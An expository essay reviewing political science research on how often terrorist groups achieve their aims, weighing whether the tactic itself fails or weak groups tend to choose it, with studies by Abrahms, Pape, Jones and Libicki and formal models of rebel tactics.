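# Why Terrorist Groups Rarely Win: The Tactic or the Groups That Choose It

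## The record of failure and two explanations for it

Terrorism is deliberate, indiscriminate violence that a non-state group directs at civilians to influence a wider audience. The groups that use it usually want something from a government, such as independence for a region, the departure of foreign troops or a new political system. Several hundred of them have come and gone since the late 1960s, and researchers now mostly agree that only a small share got what they demanded. They agree much less on why. The tactic may fail no matter who uses it, or weak groups that would lose anyway may be the ones that tend to choose it. Either explanation would produce much the same list of defeats, so we can't tell from the record alone which is right.

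Researchers paid little attention to whether terrorism works before the 2000s. Martha Crenshaw, an early terrorism scholar, observed in the 1980s that her colleagues had studied the causes of terrorism but neglected its outcomes. Around the time of the September 11 attacks, several writers argued that terrorism works. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz pointed to Palestinian gains since the early 1970s, and the political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter called terrorist groups "surprisingly successful in their aims." Such claims fit the strategic model, the view that people use terrorism because they expect it to serve political ends better than the alternatives. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) replied that the evidence for them came from formal models, single case studies and a handful of famous victories, and that nobody had examined the outcomes of a large number of groups.

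### What counts as terrorism, and as winning

Studies define terrorism slightly differently, and the differences affect their results. *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki 2008), a RAND Corporation study, uses a definition close to the one above: politically motivated violence by non-state groups against noncombatants, intended to frighten an audience. Abrahms used the US State Department's definition, which is similar on paper. In practice, the department lists any group that deliberately attacks noncombatants, including groups that mostly fight soldiers and only sometimes kill civilians. The political scientist Robert Pape, whose work on suicide attacks is discussed below, doesn't require civilian victims, so his data include the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut.

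Political success means getting the policy change, territory or power that a group says it is fighting for. Abrahms (2012) calls these outcome goals and distinguishes them from process goals, which keep a group going, such as raising money, recruiting members, getting media attention or wrecking a peace process that threatens it. Terrorism is much better at achieving process goals. About two years after Palestinian gunmen killed eleven Israeli athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics, the UN General Assembly invited Yasser Arafat to address it. The historian of terrorism Bruce Hoffman doubts that the Palestinian movement would have got that far without international terrorism, but the invitation did not give the Palestinians a state. *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a Lancaster University literature review, similarly finds that terrorism could often be considered successful as communication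 but mostly fails to force political change.

One objection to grading groups on their own stated aims is that extremists may make extravagant demands, fail to get them, and still win things that their wider community values. Abrahms answers with Pape's observation that terrorists tend to share their goals with many others in their society and differ mainly in how much they expect from violence. That seems right for nationalist groups. It is harder to believe of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, whose objective Abrahms records as a utopian society in Japan. Hopeless demands like this would lower any success rate, whatever tactic the group used.

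### Twenty-eight groups and 42 objectives

Abrahms studied the 28 groups that the State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001. Using an official list kept him from picking cases by their outcome, which tends to favor well-known victories. He listed the groups' stated objectives, 42 in all, and rated each one a total success, partial success, limited success or no success.

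He also tried to make the test easy to pass. He counted partial successes as successes and credited each group with anything it had achieved before 2001. He attributed every success to terrorism, even where a peace process may have contributed, and he did not mark groups down for counterproductive responses, such as a military reoccupation.

Abrahms counted three of the 42 objectives, or 7 percent, as successes. Two belong to Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, which drove out a multinational peacekeeping force in 1984 and the Israeli army in 2000. The third, which Abrahms rated a partial success, belongs to the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army that won control of Sri Lanka's northern and eastern coasts from 1990 on. (The Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tigers in 2009, so a recount today would probably leave two.) Including the four limited successes raises the rate to 17 percent. Abrahms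 cites a standard study of economic sanctions, which few people consider effective, that found they work 34 percent of the time.

Abrahms used RAND's incident data to divide the groups by their targets. Guerrilla groups attacked military and diplomatic targets more often than civilians, and what he calls civilian-centric groups did the reverse. A tally of his table shows that the nine guerrilla groups achieved three of their 14 objectives (21 percent), while the nineteen civilian-centric groups achieved none of their 28. Abrahms concluded that terrorism's poor success rate is "inherent to the tactic."

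These numbers are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the three successes come from just two groups. If three successes were distributed at random across the 42 objectives, all three would go to guerrilla groups about 3 percent of the time. But if two successful groups were picked at random from the 28, both would be guerrilla groups about 10 percent of the time, which makes chance a more plausible explanation. The civilian-centric groups also account for three of the four limited successes (al-Qaida, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad), a category Abrahms counted as neither success nor failure.

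Differences in goals also make it hard to isolate the effect of targets. Groups that wanted territory succeeded in three cases out of eight. Groups that wanted to transform or destroy the state they were attacking never did so (22 clear failures, plus the three limited successes of FARC in Colombia, Hamas and Islamic Jihad). Guerrilla groups also sought territory more often, in five of their 14 objectives, against three of 28 for civilian-centric groups. Abrahms considered this and decided that targets were the better predictor, since Basque and Kurdish separatists who mainly attacked civilians failed even with limited aims. But that comparison rests on eight objectives. Jones and Libicki, with far more groups, thought that the breadth of a group's goals explained its chances, and said that their result was evidence against the emphasis on targets.

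### Where 4 percent and 10 percent come from

Jones and Libicki used the same RAND database to list 648 terrorist groups that existed at some point between 1968 and 2006. For each group that had ended, they judged the main reason. They dated a group's end to the earliest sign that it no longer existed or no longer used terrorism.

By 2006, 244 of the 648 were still active. Another 136 had splintered, meaning their members had joined or founded other terrorist groups. The remaining 268 had ended in a way that took most of their members out of terrorism. Of these, 114 had moved into politics (43 percent), 107 had lost their key members to police and intelligence services (40 percent), 20 had been defeated by military force (7 percent), and 27 had won (10 percent).

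People quote this study for two quite different success rates, and both come from the same 27 victories.

| Groups in the denominator | Number | Share that won |
|---|---|---|
| Every group on the list | 648 | 4% |
| Every group that had ended, splintered ones included | 404 | 7% |
| Groups that ended and took most members out of terrorism | 268 | 10% |

The study reports the 10 percent figure. The 4 percent figure comes from dividing by all the groups, which counts the 244 active ones as failures, though some had barely started. The 10 percent figure errs the other way by leaving out the splintered groups, since a group that falls apart without reaching its aims has failed in the ordinary sense. The middle row is probably the fairest measure of how often terrorist groups that have ended got what they wanted.

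All three figures count a group as victorious if its objective came about, whether or not the group contributed, so they don't measure how often terrorism works. For example, several Armenian groups disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent, an outcome they had demanded but not caused. Jones and Libicki say that terrorism had little or nothing to do with the result in most of the victories they counted.

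Some groups in the large "politics" category, however, got a good part of what they wanted. RENAMO, a rebel movement in Mozambique, signed a peace agreement in 1992 and won 112 seats in the national assembly in 1994. The FMLN, a left-wing guerrilla front in El Salvador, won reforms of the army and police in its settlement. But the category also includes tiny groups, such as a French one that set off a few bombs over the war in Afghanistan and then returned to ordinary protest. A more generous coder could therefore add some successes to the 27 in this data, but far fewer than 114.

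In the same study, groups with more than 1,000 members won over 25 percent of the time, while victory was rare below that size. Nearly two-thirds of all terrorist groups since 1968 had fewer than 100 members. None of the 45 religious groups that ended had won, nor had any group that sought a social revolution or an empire spanning several countries. Size may partly result from success, since a group that is visibly winning presumably finds it easier to recruit. Even so, the average terrorist group in this record has a few dozen members, no army and little support. Such a group would be unlikely to overturn a policy, let alone a government, by any method.

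The third large count is in Audrey Kurth Cronin's book *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), which covers 457 groups. Other writers often quote her success rate as under 5 percent. The Lancaster review gives a range of 7 to 13 percent across three studies, including hers, for groups that achieved "some, or all" of their objectives. The lower figure probably covers only groups that achieved their aims in full, which would explain the difference. Fewer than 18 percent of her groups ever negotiated with a government, and only about a third of those talks produced an agreement. Reviewing the book for Middle East Quarterly (2010), Abrahms stressed her case studies of the few winners, such as the African National Congress, which she concluded had succeeded despite killing civilians, not because of it. He was not a neutral reader, since the book supports his own thesis.

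### Pape's half

Pape (2003), by contrast, claims in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* that suicide terrorism works. He collected every suicide attack he could find in the world's news media from 1980 to 2001, 188 in all, and grouped nearly all of them into 16 campaigns. Eleven campaigns had finished. In six of the eleven, he found that the target state had moved significantly toward the attackers' political goals, and he called this a success rate of about half. He compared it with military and economic coercion between states, which works less than a third of the time by the same standards.

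The six gains are unequal. One was complete. American and French forces left Lebanon after Hezbollah's attacks of 1983, and Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the reason was the risk of another suicide attack on the Marines. Three were partial Israeli withdrawals, from most of southern Lebanon in 1985, parts of Gaza in 1994 and parts of the West Bank in 1995. Another was the Sri Lankan government's decision to open talks with the Tamil Tigers, which did not lead to a Tamil state. The last was Israel's release of the Hamas leader Ahmed Yassin in 1997, which Pape himself attributes to American and Jordanian pressure after Israeli agents botched an assassination in Jordan.

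Pape acknowledged that most of these gains were modest. Israeli settlement in the occupied territories almost doubled during the years of the apparent concessions, and he expected more ambitious suicide campaigns to fail because they can't inflict enough pain to make a state give up something central to its security or wealth. Abrahms objected that Pape had counted tactical gains as if they were the groups' core objectives. The sample is also narrow, since ten of the eleven campaigns were against Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey, and four organizations ran all eleven. Every campaign included attacks on soldiers, so much of what Pape measured is closer to guerrilla war than to violence against civilians.

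With the same yardstick laid against each study, most of the dispute goes away.

| Study | What it counts | Full success | Looser standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrahms | 42 objectives of 28 groups | 2 (5%) | 7 (17%), with partial and limited successes |
| Jones and Libicki | 648 groups | 27 (4% of all, 10% of the 268) | no separate figure |
| Pape | 11 finished suicide campaigns | 1 (9%) | 6 (55%), with any notable concession |

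According to the Lancaster review, the political scientist Peter Krause examined these studies in 2013 and called the dispute a "debate that wasn't." He concluded that terrorism mostly fails as a political strategy, after accounting for differences in the studies' standards and choice of cases. The looser column still shows a real gap between Pape and the others. The groups probably explain part of that gap, since Hezbollah, Hamas and the Tigers were among the strongest organizations ever to use terrorism.

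The best-known criticism of Pape comes from Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008). In *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, they pointed out that he had collected only cases in which groups used suicide attacks, which methodologists call sampling on the dependent variable. They showed that his data could do little to test his claim that foreign occupation leads to suicide terrorism.

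To know whether occupation raises the risk that a terrorist attack will be a suicide attack, one needs the share of suicide attacks among attacks motivated by occupation and the same share among all other attacks. Occupation was the motive in 178 of Pape's 188 suicide attacks, but there were about 4,155 terrorist attacks in the period, and his data don't include the motives for the other 3,967. If occupation motivated all of those as well, suicide attacks make up 178 of 4,145 occupation attacks, about 4 percent, and all 10 of the remaining attacks, so occupation lowers the risk by 0.957, where 1 is the maximum. If occupation motivated none of them, the estimate is nearly the opposite extreme, which the article puts at 0.944. Pape's data are consistent with any estimate in between. He disputed the criticism in 2008, and Ashworth and colleagues restated it in a rejoinder that August.

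Pape's success rate has the same problem, though that wasn't their point. He counts gains in six of eleven campaigns, which shows how groups fared with suicide attacks but not how the same groups, or similar ones, would have fared without them. He does offer some evidence on this, since in every dispute except Turkey's the cause gained more after the turn to suicide attacks than before it. But Hezbollah and the Tigers were waging conventional attacks at the same time, and Israel had already promised in the Oslo Accords to leave the places it left in 1994 and 1995, though Pape argues that the bombings sped this up. A before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effect of suicide attacks from that of other changes during a long war.

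The studies that report failure have an equally large gap, because Abrahms, Jones and Libicki, and Cronin all counted only groups that used terrorism. A 7 percent success rate is low compared with that of sanctions, but states impose sanctions, often on weaker states. None of these studies measured how often a small, outlawed group gets a government to change course by strikes, leaflets, sabotage or ambushes of soldiers, so that rate could be 3 percent or 30 percent.

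### Tactic or actor

This leaves two explanations for the record.

The tactic explanation is that attacking civilians doesn't win concessions or power, whoever does it. Abrahms holds this view because he thinks governments take the killing of their civilians as a sign that the group wants to destroy them, and so see no point in conceding anything. If he is right, even a strong, disciplined and intelligent group would hurt its own cause by taking up terrorism.

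The actor explanation is that terrorism looks ineffective because the groups that choose it would mostly have failed anyway. They are too small to fight an army, or badly organized, or committed to goals that no government could grant, or their members care more about belonging to the group than about results. If this fully explains the record, we can learn very little from these failures about how well terrorism would work for a capable group.

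Abrahms writes in a footnote that anyone who says terrorist groups coerce badly because they are weaker than states concedes that these groups seldom change policy. That is a fair reply to people who say terrorist groups usually win, but it doesn't explain why the groups fail, because a reader can agree that they seldom win and still blame their weakness.

His comparison of guerrilla and civilian-centric groups seems to support the tactic explanation better than anything else in the early studies. But a group needs fighters, weapons and usually some territory before it can aim most of its attacks at soldiers. Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers had all three. Attacking military targets is thus partly a sign of strength, and strength would help a group win whether or not it also avoided attacking civilians. Strength is therefore a confounder, a trait that affects both the choice of terrorism and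 the outcome.

The two explanations can both be partly true, and a little notation shows how they add up. Take a set of groups that use terrorism (users) and a set that don't (non-users). Write $S_1$ for the rate at which a set of groups succeeds if it uses terrorism and $S_0$ for the rate if it doesn't. What a researcher can observe is $S_1$ for the users and $S_0$ for the non-users. The gap between them splits exactly in two:

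$$S_1(\text{users}) - S_0(\text{non-users}) = [S_1(\text{users}) - S_0(\text{users})] + [S_0(\text{users}) - S_0(\text{non-users})]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the tactic on the groups that used it. The second is a selection effect, the difference in success rates between users and non-users that would have existed even if nobody had used terrorism. The identity holds because $S_0(\text{users})$ is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. It is the only quantity in the identity that nobody can observe, because it is the success rate the users would have had if they had done something else. All the methods researchers have tried on this problem are ways of estimating it.

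An invented example shows how large the second bracket can be. Suppose there are 100 groups, and terrorism makes no difference to any group's chance of success. Fifty groups are capable and succeed 30 percent of the time, while the other fifty are weak and succeed 5 percent of the time. Ten of the capable groups and forty of the weak ones use terrorism.

| | Capable groups | Weak groups | Total |
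|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 groups, 3 succeed | 40 groups, 2 succeed | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Non-users | 40 groups, 12 succeed | 10 groups, 0.5 succeed | 12.5 of 50 (25%) |

Groups that use terrorism succeed 10 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for groups that do not use it. Here the tactic itself has no effect. The whole 15-point gap is due to selection, because weaker groups are more likely to choose terrorism. The gap disappears when capable groups are compared with capable groups and weak groups with weak ones. Someone who saw only the overall success rates would wrongly conclude that terrorism cuts a group's chances by more than half.

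Now suppose terrorism halves the chances of success for every group that uses it. Their success rate drops to 5 percent, and the gap between them and other groups grows to 20 percentage points, of which 5 come from the tactic and 15 from selection. A researcher who attributed the whole gap to terrorism would be right that it hurts a group's chances but would overestimate the harm by a factor of four.

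Selection can also make terrorism look more effective than it is. Suppose that forty capable groups and ten weak ones use terrorism, and it still halves their chances. Then users succeed 12.5 percent of the time and non-users 10 percent, so a harmful tactic looks mildly useful. We therefore can't correct the record for selection without knowing which groups turn to terrorism. In Pape's sample of suicide campaigns, some of them were very capable.

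The first bracket measures only what terrorism did to the groups that chose it. If most of those groups were weak, it provides little evidence of how terrorism would affect a strong group, which might suffer less from a public backlash or might have much more to lose.

### Groups that never make the lists

The researcher in the example sees all 100 groups, but real lists leave many out, and not at random. Selection therefore affects the data as well as the choice of tactic.

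The State Department lists groups that were active and mattered to the United States. Abrahms's 28 groups had been active since 1978 on average, and only four had formed after 1990. He saw this as an advantage because every group had had time to achieve something. It also means his sample consists of survivors. It excludes, for example, a group that bombed a few banks and dissolved within months. A much-repeated estimate, which predates any global list of terrorist groups, is that nine in ten last less than a year. Leaving out groups that collapse early makes the success rate look too high.

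The same list also leaves out groups that won and then stopped fighting. The African National Congress, which Jones and Libicki treat as one of the most important successes of the period, stopped its attacks in 1989 and became a legal party in 1990, so it couldn't be on a list that began in 2001. Hezbollah is on the list despite its victories because it kept fighting for other goals. It is hard to say whether the missing failures or the missing winners matter more. There must be far more groups that failed early than groups that won and stopped, but when a sample contains only three successes, adding two or three would roughly double the success rate.

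RAND's list is much longer but also has gaps. Its compilers worked from media reports and recorded only international incidents until 1998, so they could easily miss a group that attacked only at home before then. Nearly 40 percent of the small groups on the list operated in high-income countries. Jones and Libicki suggest that rich democracies may rarely produce large groups, or that small groups may be more visible where there are more reporters.

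The worst gap in the record is among groups that never use terrorism. A weak group that bombs a market gets into the news and then into a database, but one with the same grievance that holds meetings and prints a newspaper usually gets into neither. Any comparison that uses the historical record will therefore miss most of the weak non-users. Removing all ten of them from the invented example raises the success rate for non-users from 25 to 30 percent, which makes terrorism look worse than before even though it still has no effect. If half of the weak users are missing instead, because they folded before anyone recorded them, the rate for users rises from 10 to about 13 percent and terrorism looks a little better.

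As a remedy, Ashworth and colleagues proposed collecting data on groups with similar grievances, some of which use terrorism and some of which don't. They admit that such data are hard to collect, because researchers must decide which groups to include before knowing what tactics the groups chose. Civil wars make this easier because a rebel army enters the records by fighting a government on a large scale, whether or not it also uses terrorism. Page Fortna's comparison of rebel groups (2015) uses civil wars for this reason.

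## Theories of who turns to terrorism and why it fails

To estimate how terrorist groups would have fared with another method, researchers need to explain why those groups chose terrorism and how governments react when a group kills civilians.

### A weapon of the weak

Crenshaw (1981), in *The Causes of Terrorism*, admitted that calling terrorism the weapon of the weak was hackneyed, but she thought it was right and tried to explain why. She treated the organization as the decision-maker and assumed that it picks means that fit its goals, given what it believes about its situation. An organization that faces a much stronger government can't beat the army in the field. Terrorism takes only a few people and little money, and the possible reward is large, so it can look like the best item on a short list. (Crenshaw's definition covers attacks on officials as well as civilians, including Michael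 Collins's campaign against British intelligence in Ireland in 1919–21. Her argument is therefore about small-scale clandestine violence in general.)

Crenshaw thought groups could be weak for different reasons. Some governments suppress all opposition, so a group with popular aims has no way to organize its supporters. The FLN, which fought French rule in Algeria from 1954, used terrorism to win a mass following that it could not have built openly. Other groups are weak because few people share their aims, or because they lack the patience to persuade people. She put most terrorist groups in Western Europe and Japan in the 1970s in this category, since they could have campaigned legally.

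Why a group is weak affects how it would have fared without terrorism. A suppressed movement with a large potential following might have won by other means. The Red Army Faction, a small revolutionary group in West Germany, would presumably have failed through peaceful campaigning too.

Groups also choose when to strike. The IRA fought Britain after the First World War, the Irgun (a Zionist underground army in Palestine) fought it after the Second, and the FLN rose against France just after the French defeat in Indochina. If groups tend to strike when an empire is exhausted, some will win because of that exhaustion, and their success will be wrongly attributed to terrorism. But Crenshaw also suspected that terrorism is most likely where a small elite is angry and the public is passive, conditions in which no method has much chance. Selection could therefore raise or lower terrorism's measured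 success rate. She offered her cases, drawn from the best-documented campaigns since 1878, as illustrations, not tests.

### How rebel leaders choose a tactic

Crenshaw's argument leaves open how weak a group has to be, and what it does when its fortunes change. Bueno de Mesquita (2013), in *Rebel Tactics*, built a mathematical model of that choice. The players are the rebel leaders, who act as one, and a large population. The leaders can use conventional tactics, such as battles for territory, or irregular tactics, meaning terrorism and guerrilla attacks, or they can give up. Each round of the conflict runs in this order:

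1. Everyone in the population decides whether to join the rebellion or stay in ordinary life.
2. The leaders see what share of the population has joined and choose a tactic. They can give up only if nobody has joined.
3. If there is fighting, it leaves the organization stronger or weaker than before, and everyone sees the result.

The game has two rounds, and leaders who give up can't come back.

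Write $\lambda$ for the share of the population that joins. Write $\kappa$ for the organization's capacity, which covers whatever makes it effective apart from numbers, such as money, weapons and internal unity. The leaders' returns from the two kinds of fighting are

$$\text{conventional: } \kappa\,\theta_C\,\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{irregular: } \kappa\,(\theta_I\,\lambda + \tau)$$

$\theta_C$ and $\theta_I$ measure how much each tactic gains from extra fighters, and $\tau$ is what the leaders can achieve with irregular attacks on their own. Bueno de Mesquita assumes that $\tau$ is positive, so irregular attacks are better when nobody joins, and that $\theta_C$ is larger than $\theta_I + \tau$, so conventional war is better when everybody joins. People who join get the same return as the leaders, minus a cost. People who stay out get the value they place on ordinary life. The leaders value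 ordinary life less than anyone else, perhaps because they are more committed or because they would face prison.

If anyone joins, the leaders prefer conventional war when $\kappa\theta_C\lambda \geq \kappa(\theta_I\lambda + \tau)$, which simplifies to

$$\lambda \geq \frac{\tau}{\theta_C - \theta_I}$$

Capacity cancels out of the comparison between the two ways of fighting, so only the number of recruits matters directly. Capacity still has a large indirect effect, because people are more willing to join an organization that looks capable.

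To illustrate with invented numbers, let $\theta_C = 10$, $\theta_I = 3$, and $\tau = 2$, and let joining lower a person's payoff by 1. Ordinary life is worth between 9 and 10 to members of the population and 1 to the leaders. In the final round, when there are no later rounds to consider, the leaders behave as follows.

| Capacity | Who joins | What the leaders do | Leaders' return |
|---|---|---|---|
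| 1.1 or more | Everyone | Conventional war | 11 or more |
| 0.5 to just under 1.1 | Nobody | Irregular attacks | 1 to 2.2 |
| Below 0.5 | Nobody | Give up | 1 |

At a capacity of 1.1, someone who joins along with everyone else gets 11 minus 1, or 10, which just matches the best payoff available in ordinary life. If capacity is slightly lower, the people with the best alternatives stay home. That lowers the return for the rest, who then stay home too, and the army never forms.

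An organization with a capacity of 1.1 and one with a capacity of 1 are nearly identical, but the first fights a conventional war and gets 11, while the second uses irregular attacks and gets 2. If the weaker organization had tried conventional war with no recruits, it would have got nothing, so the tactic helps it by 2. The selection effect is minus 11, so someone who looked only at tactics would conclude that irregular attacks left the weaker organization 9 worse off.

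Bueno de Mesquita puts the most stress on his result about the value of ordinary life. When capacity is held at 1 and ordinary life is worse by one unit or more for everyone, the whole population joins and the war is conventional. If ordinary life is better by more than one unit, even the leaders give up. Irregular violence occurs only in between, when life is too good for most people to rebel but not good enough to tempt the leaders away. He therefore argues that studies looking for a steady rise in terrorism as opportunities get worse are looking for the wrong pattern.

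A successful government campaign can also produce terrorism. As the organization loses capacity and recruits, its leaders turn to attacks that need few people. Bueno de Mesquita interprets the 2010 suicide bombings in the Moscow subway this way, since they came after Russian forces had worn down the Chechen rebellion. In such cases the defeat comes before the terrorism, so terrorism can't have caused it. Leaders also have a reason to continue after attacks have stopped producing results. As long as the organization exists, it can benefit from a lucky change in circumstances, and it can still give up later if none comes.

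The model also allows for the opposite path, in which a small campaign that goes better than people expected persuades them that the rebels are capable, draws in recruits and grows into a conventional war. Bueno de Mesquita cites the Algerian war of independence as one example.

In his model, rebel leaders collect benefits, such as territory or concessions, for as long as they fight, but they can't win. He expects that a version with a chance of victory would give very similar results. The bigger limitation for our purposes is that "irregular tactics" covers both ambushing a patrol and bombing a market, and neither makes anyone angrier in the model. Since $\tau$ is positive by assumption, the model can show how weakness alone would produce a record of failure, but it can't show that the tactic is harmless to the group's cause.

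*Economic Shocks and Rebel Tactics*, a study of Colombia, supports part of the theory. Using plausibly random changes in local income, it found that insurgents favored irregular tactics when government forces gained revenue and civilians' opportunities improved, and conventional tactics when they themselves grew stronger.

### Groups that can't hold territory

A group's capacity is hard to observe, but outsiders can usually tell whether it holds territory. In *How Armed Groups Fight*, de la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca (2015) argue that holding territory largely determines how a group fights. A group with territory can set up camps, train recruits and store heavy weapons. It can also attack a police station with a large team and stay there afterward. A group without territory has to hide among its enemies, so it is more likely to leave a bomb at the station and disappear.

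They tested this on 122 groups using the 1970–1997 portion of the Global Terrorism Database, which also covers much civil war violence. The sample included only groups that had killed at least ten people, carried out more than ten attacks and lasted more than a year. For each group, they calculated the share of attacks that were bombings and the share that were facility attacks, in which a team typically occupies a place. For the years before 1989, they estimate that an underground group with fewer than 1,000 members would use bombs in 45 percent of its attacks, compared with 21 percent for a similar-sized group that governed villages or towns. Size mattered less, since having more than 1,000 members lowered an underground group's share of bombings only to 31 percent.

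Comparing the same groups in different places provides more persuasive evidence. Groups that governed territory elsewhere in a country used bombs in 35 percent of their attacks in its two largest cities, where the state is usually in control, and in 11 percent of their attacks in the rest of the country. Ideology and leadership can't explain the difference because they were the same in both places, but the different targets in cities might.

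De la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca respond to the possible objection that groups win territory because they use guerrilla tactics. They argue that every group starts underground and soon learns how strong the state is. Shining Path, a Maoist group in Peru, controlled large areas within a year of taking up arms, while the Red Army Faction never tried to control territory. The Provisional IRA held neighborhoods in Belfast and Derry until the British army retook them in 1972, and then went back to covert attacks. If they are right, the strength of the state shapes both a group's tactics and its prospects, and so confounds the relationship between the two.

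Their measure doesn't separate civilian from military targets, however, since a bomb can kill soldiers and a raid can end in a massacre of villagers. An earlier article by the same scholars and a third colleague has a more serious version of this problem. Calle, Foley and Sanchez-Cuenca (2011) define terrorist groups by their secrecy and their inability to control territory, and find that such groups do worse than guerrillas. Because that definition already makes these groups weak, we can't tell from the finding whether attacking civilians hurts a group's chances. Labeling whole groups is risky in any case because, as Carter (2012) points out in *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks*, many groups use both kinds of attack.

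### Why killing civilians might backfire

Abrahms's explanation starts with the people who are attacked. It draws on correspondent inference, an idea of the social psychologist Edward Jones, who found that people tend to judge what someone wants from the immediate effects of what they do. In Cato Unbound's *Does Terrorism Really Pay Politically?*, Abrahms illustrates this with Jones's example of a boy who sees his mother close a door. The room becomes quieter, and the boy concludes that she wanted to shut out the noise. Applied to terrorism, the argument runs as follows:

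1. A group with a limited demand, such as the withdrawal of foreign troops, kills civilians in the country it wants to influence.
2. People in that country experience deaths, fear and disruption, and most of them know little about the group's demand.
3. They conclude that death and disruption are what the group wants.
4. If the group wants to destroy their society, withdrawing the troops will not satisfy it.
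5. The government sees nothing to gain from a concession, so it refuses and often strikes back.

Abrahms's main example is the American reaction to September 11. Al-Qaida had demanded that American forces leave the Persian Gulf. When Americans became afraid to fly, President George W. Bush said that the terrorists "want us to stop flying." When the economy shrank, he said they wanted the economy to stop. According to Abrahms, al-Qaida had said almost nothing about flying or the economy, and the United States responded by increasing its troops in the Gulf fifteenfold. Bush had political reasons to describe the enemy this way, so his speeches are weak evidence of what his administration privately believed. Experiments on public reactions, discussed below, provide a more direct test.

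The theory also applies only to groups whose demands are more modest than their violence suggests. When a group does want to destroy a state, the public judges its aims correctly. The government then refuses its demands because of those aims, and would probably do so even if the group attacked only soldiers.

A government may also understand a demand and still doubt that the violence would stop if it gave in. In *The Strategies of Terrorism*, Kydd and Walter (2006) explain that when an attack occurs during peace talks, the government can't tell whether the leaders it is negotiating with are unable to stop it or unwilling to. Israelis often asked this about Yasser Arafat. Even a sincere crackdown may not reassure them, because they can see the attacks more easily than the crackdown. Concessions can also encourage other groups. Kydd and Walter say that Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon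 in May 2000 convinced Hamas that Israeli resolve was weakening, and encouraged it to launch the second intifada that September.

A simple inequality puts these considerations together. Suppose $v$ is the harm a government expects from further attacks and $q$ is the probability that they would stop if it gave in. Giving in costs $x$ directly, plus $r$ for the challengers it would encourage. The government should concede when

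$$q\,v > x + r$$

Suppose $x + r$ is 30. A group that attacks soldiers threatens harm of 50, and the government thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the group would stop if it received the concession. Conceding is therefore worth 35, which is more than 30, so the government concedes. If the group attacks civilians, the threatened harm doubles to 100, but the government's confidence that it would stop falls to 25 percent. Conceding is then worth only 25, which is below 30, so the government refuses despite the greater threat.

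A stronger group might still win a concession. If it could threaten harm of 200 and confidence stayed at 25 percent, a concession would be worth 50. For the tactic to fail for every group, confidence has to keep falling as the harm grows. Abrahms's logic suggests it would, since a bloodier attack looks even more like an attempt at destruction, but this is an empirical question.

Some of the distrust has little to do with the tactic. A group that can't control its own factions can't promise peace, whether it attacks soldiers or civilians. Kydd and Walter note that a united opposition can make peace and deliver it, while a divided one may struggle to. A disciplined organization might therefore bargain more easily than most of the groups in the historical record.

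### How terrorism might work

Kydd and Walter nevertheless think terrorism often works. They see it as costly signaling, which means showing something about yourself by doing what a bluffer wouldn't. If al-Qaida had merely announced on September 10, 2001, that it would kill 3,000 Americans unless the United States left Saudi Arabia, the threat would have had much less effect than the attacks did. Kydd and Walter distinguish five strategies, which differ in whose beliefs the group wants to change and how.

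| Strategy | Audience | What the group wants it to believe | When it should work best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition | Enemy government | The group can keep imposing serious costs | The government has little at stake, can't easily retaliate and tolerates few losses |
| Intimidation | Local population | The group can punish disobedience and the government can't stop it | The state is weak |
| Provocation | Local population | The government is brutal, as its overreaction shows | The government is harsh enough to overreact but won't wipe out the group's supporters |
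| Spoiling | Enemy government | Moderates on the group's side won't keep a peace deal | Peace talks are under way and the moderates look strong |
| Outbidding | Local population | The group is more committed than its rivals | Several groups compete for the same supporters |

Attrition is the only one of these strategies that tries to extract a concession directly. Under Kydd and Walter's conditions, it should usually fail against a government with a lot at stake. They say the United States left Lebanon after the 1983 barracks bombing because it had only a marginal interest there. But 31 of the 42 groups on the State Department's list in 2005 wanted to replace a regime, which few governments would consider marginal. Kydd and Walter also count the American withdrawal from Saudi Arabia after September 11 as a success, although they acknowledge that the troops left for Iraq.

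Provocation takes longer to work. Kydd and Walter cite the political scientist David Lake's argument that an attack can reveal information about the government. Moderates may hope for a negotiated settlement, but if the government responds with indiscriminate force, they learn what its leaders are like and how willing those leaders are to negotiate. Supporting the extremists then looks less foolish, and the group gains recruits and strength for later bargaining. ETA, the Basque separatist group, benefited this way when Spanish repression turned many Basques against the government, including some who didn't condone ETA's attacks. A study that looks only for concessions soon after an attack would miss such gains, although ETA never got an independent state.

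Provocation and correspondent inference give conflicting accounts of September 11. Kydd and Walter think al-Qaida probably wanted both to wear the United States down and to goad it into overreacting, and they quote Osama bin Laden's 2004 boast that it had been easy to provoke the Bush administration. Abrahms thinks observers who credit al-Qaida with provoking the invasions are making the mistake Jones described. The timing of bin Laden's statements slightly favors Abrahms. Bin Laden made the boast after the wars had begun, when he had good reason to claim he had planned them. In 1996, before the attacks, he had mocked the United States for leaving Lebanon and Somalia after losing soldiers, which suggests he expected it to leave the Gulf too.

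Spoiling, or using attacks to prevent a deal, depends on the government doubting that attacks will stop. The same doubt hurts groups that want a deal. Hamas stepped up its attacks before the Israeli elections of 1996 and 2001, when the more conciliatory Labor Party was in office. Terrorism may therefore be quite effective at wrecking agreements even if it is bad at producing them.

In outbidding, a group uses violence to compete with rivals on its own side, which can explain attacks that get nothing from the enemy. *Restrained Insurgents* (2023) describes groups that instead compete by limiting their violence, especially against civilians, which can win over supporters whom harsher rivals repel.

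The main weakness of the signaling argument is that terrorism takes few resources. A signal separates strong groups from weak ones only if the weak can't send it, and Crenshaw thought weak groups liked terrorism because it was within their means. In the invented example of 100 groups above, half of all groups are capable, but only one in five of those that use terrorism is. A government that learns only that a group has turned to terrorism should therefore lower its estimate of the chance that the group is capable from 50 to 20 percent. A plain-language summary of *Rebel Tactics* (2013) draws the same lesson, that such attacks mean rebels "are losing, not winning."

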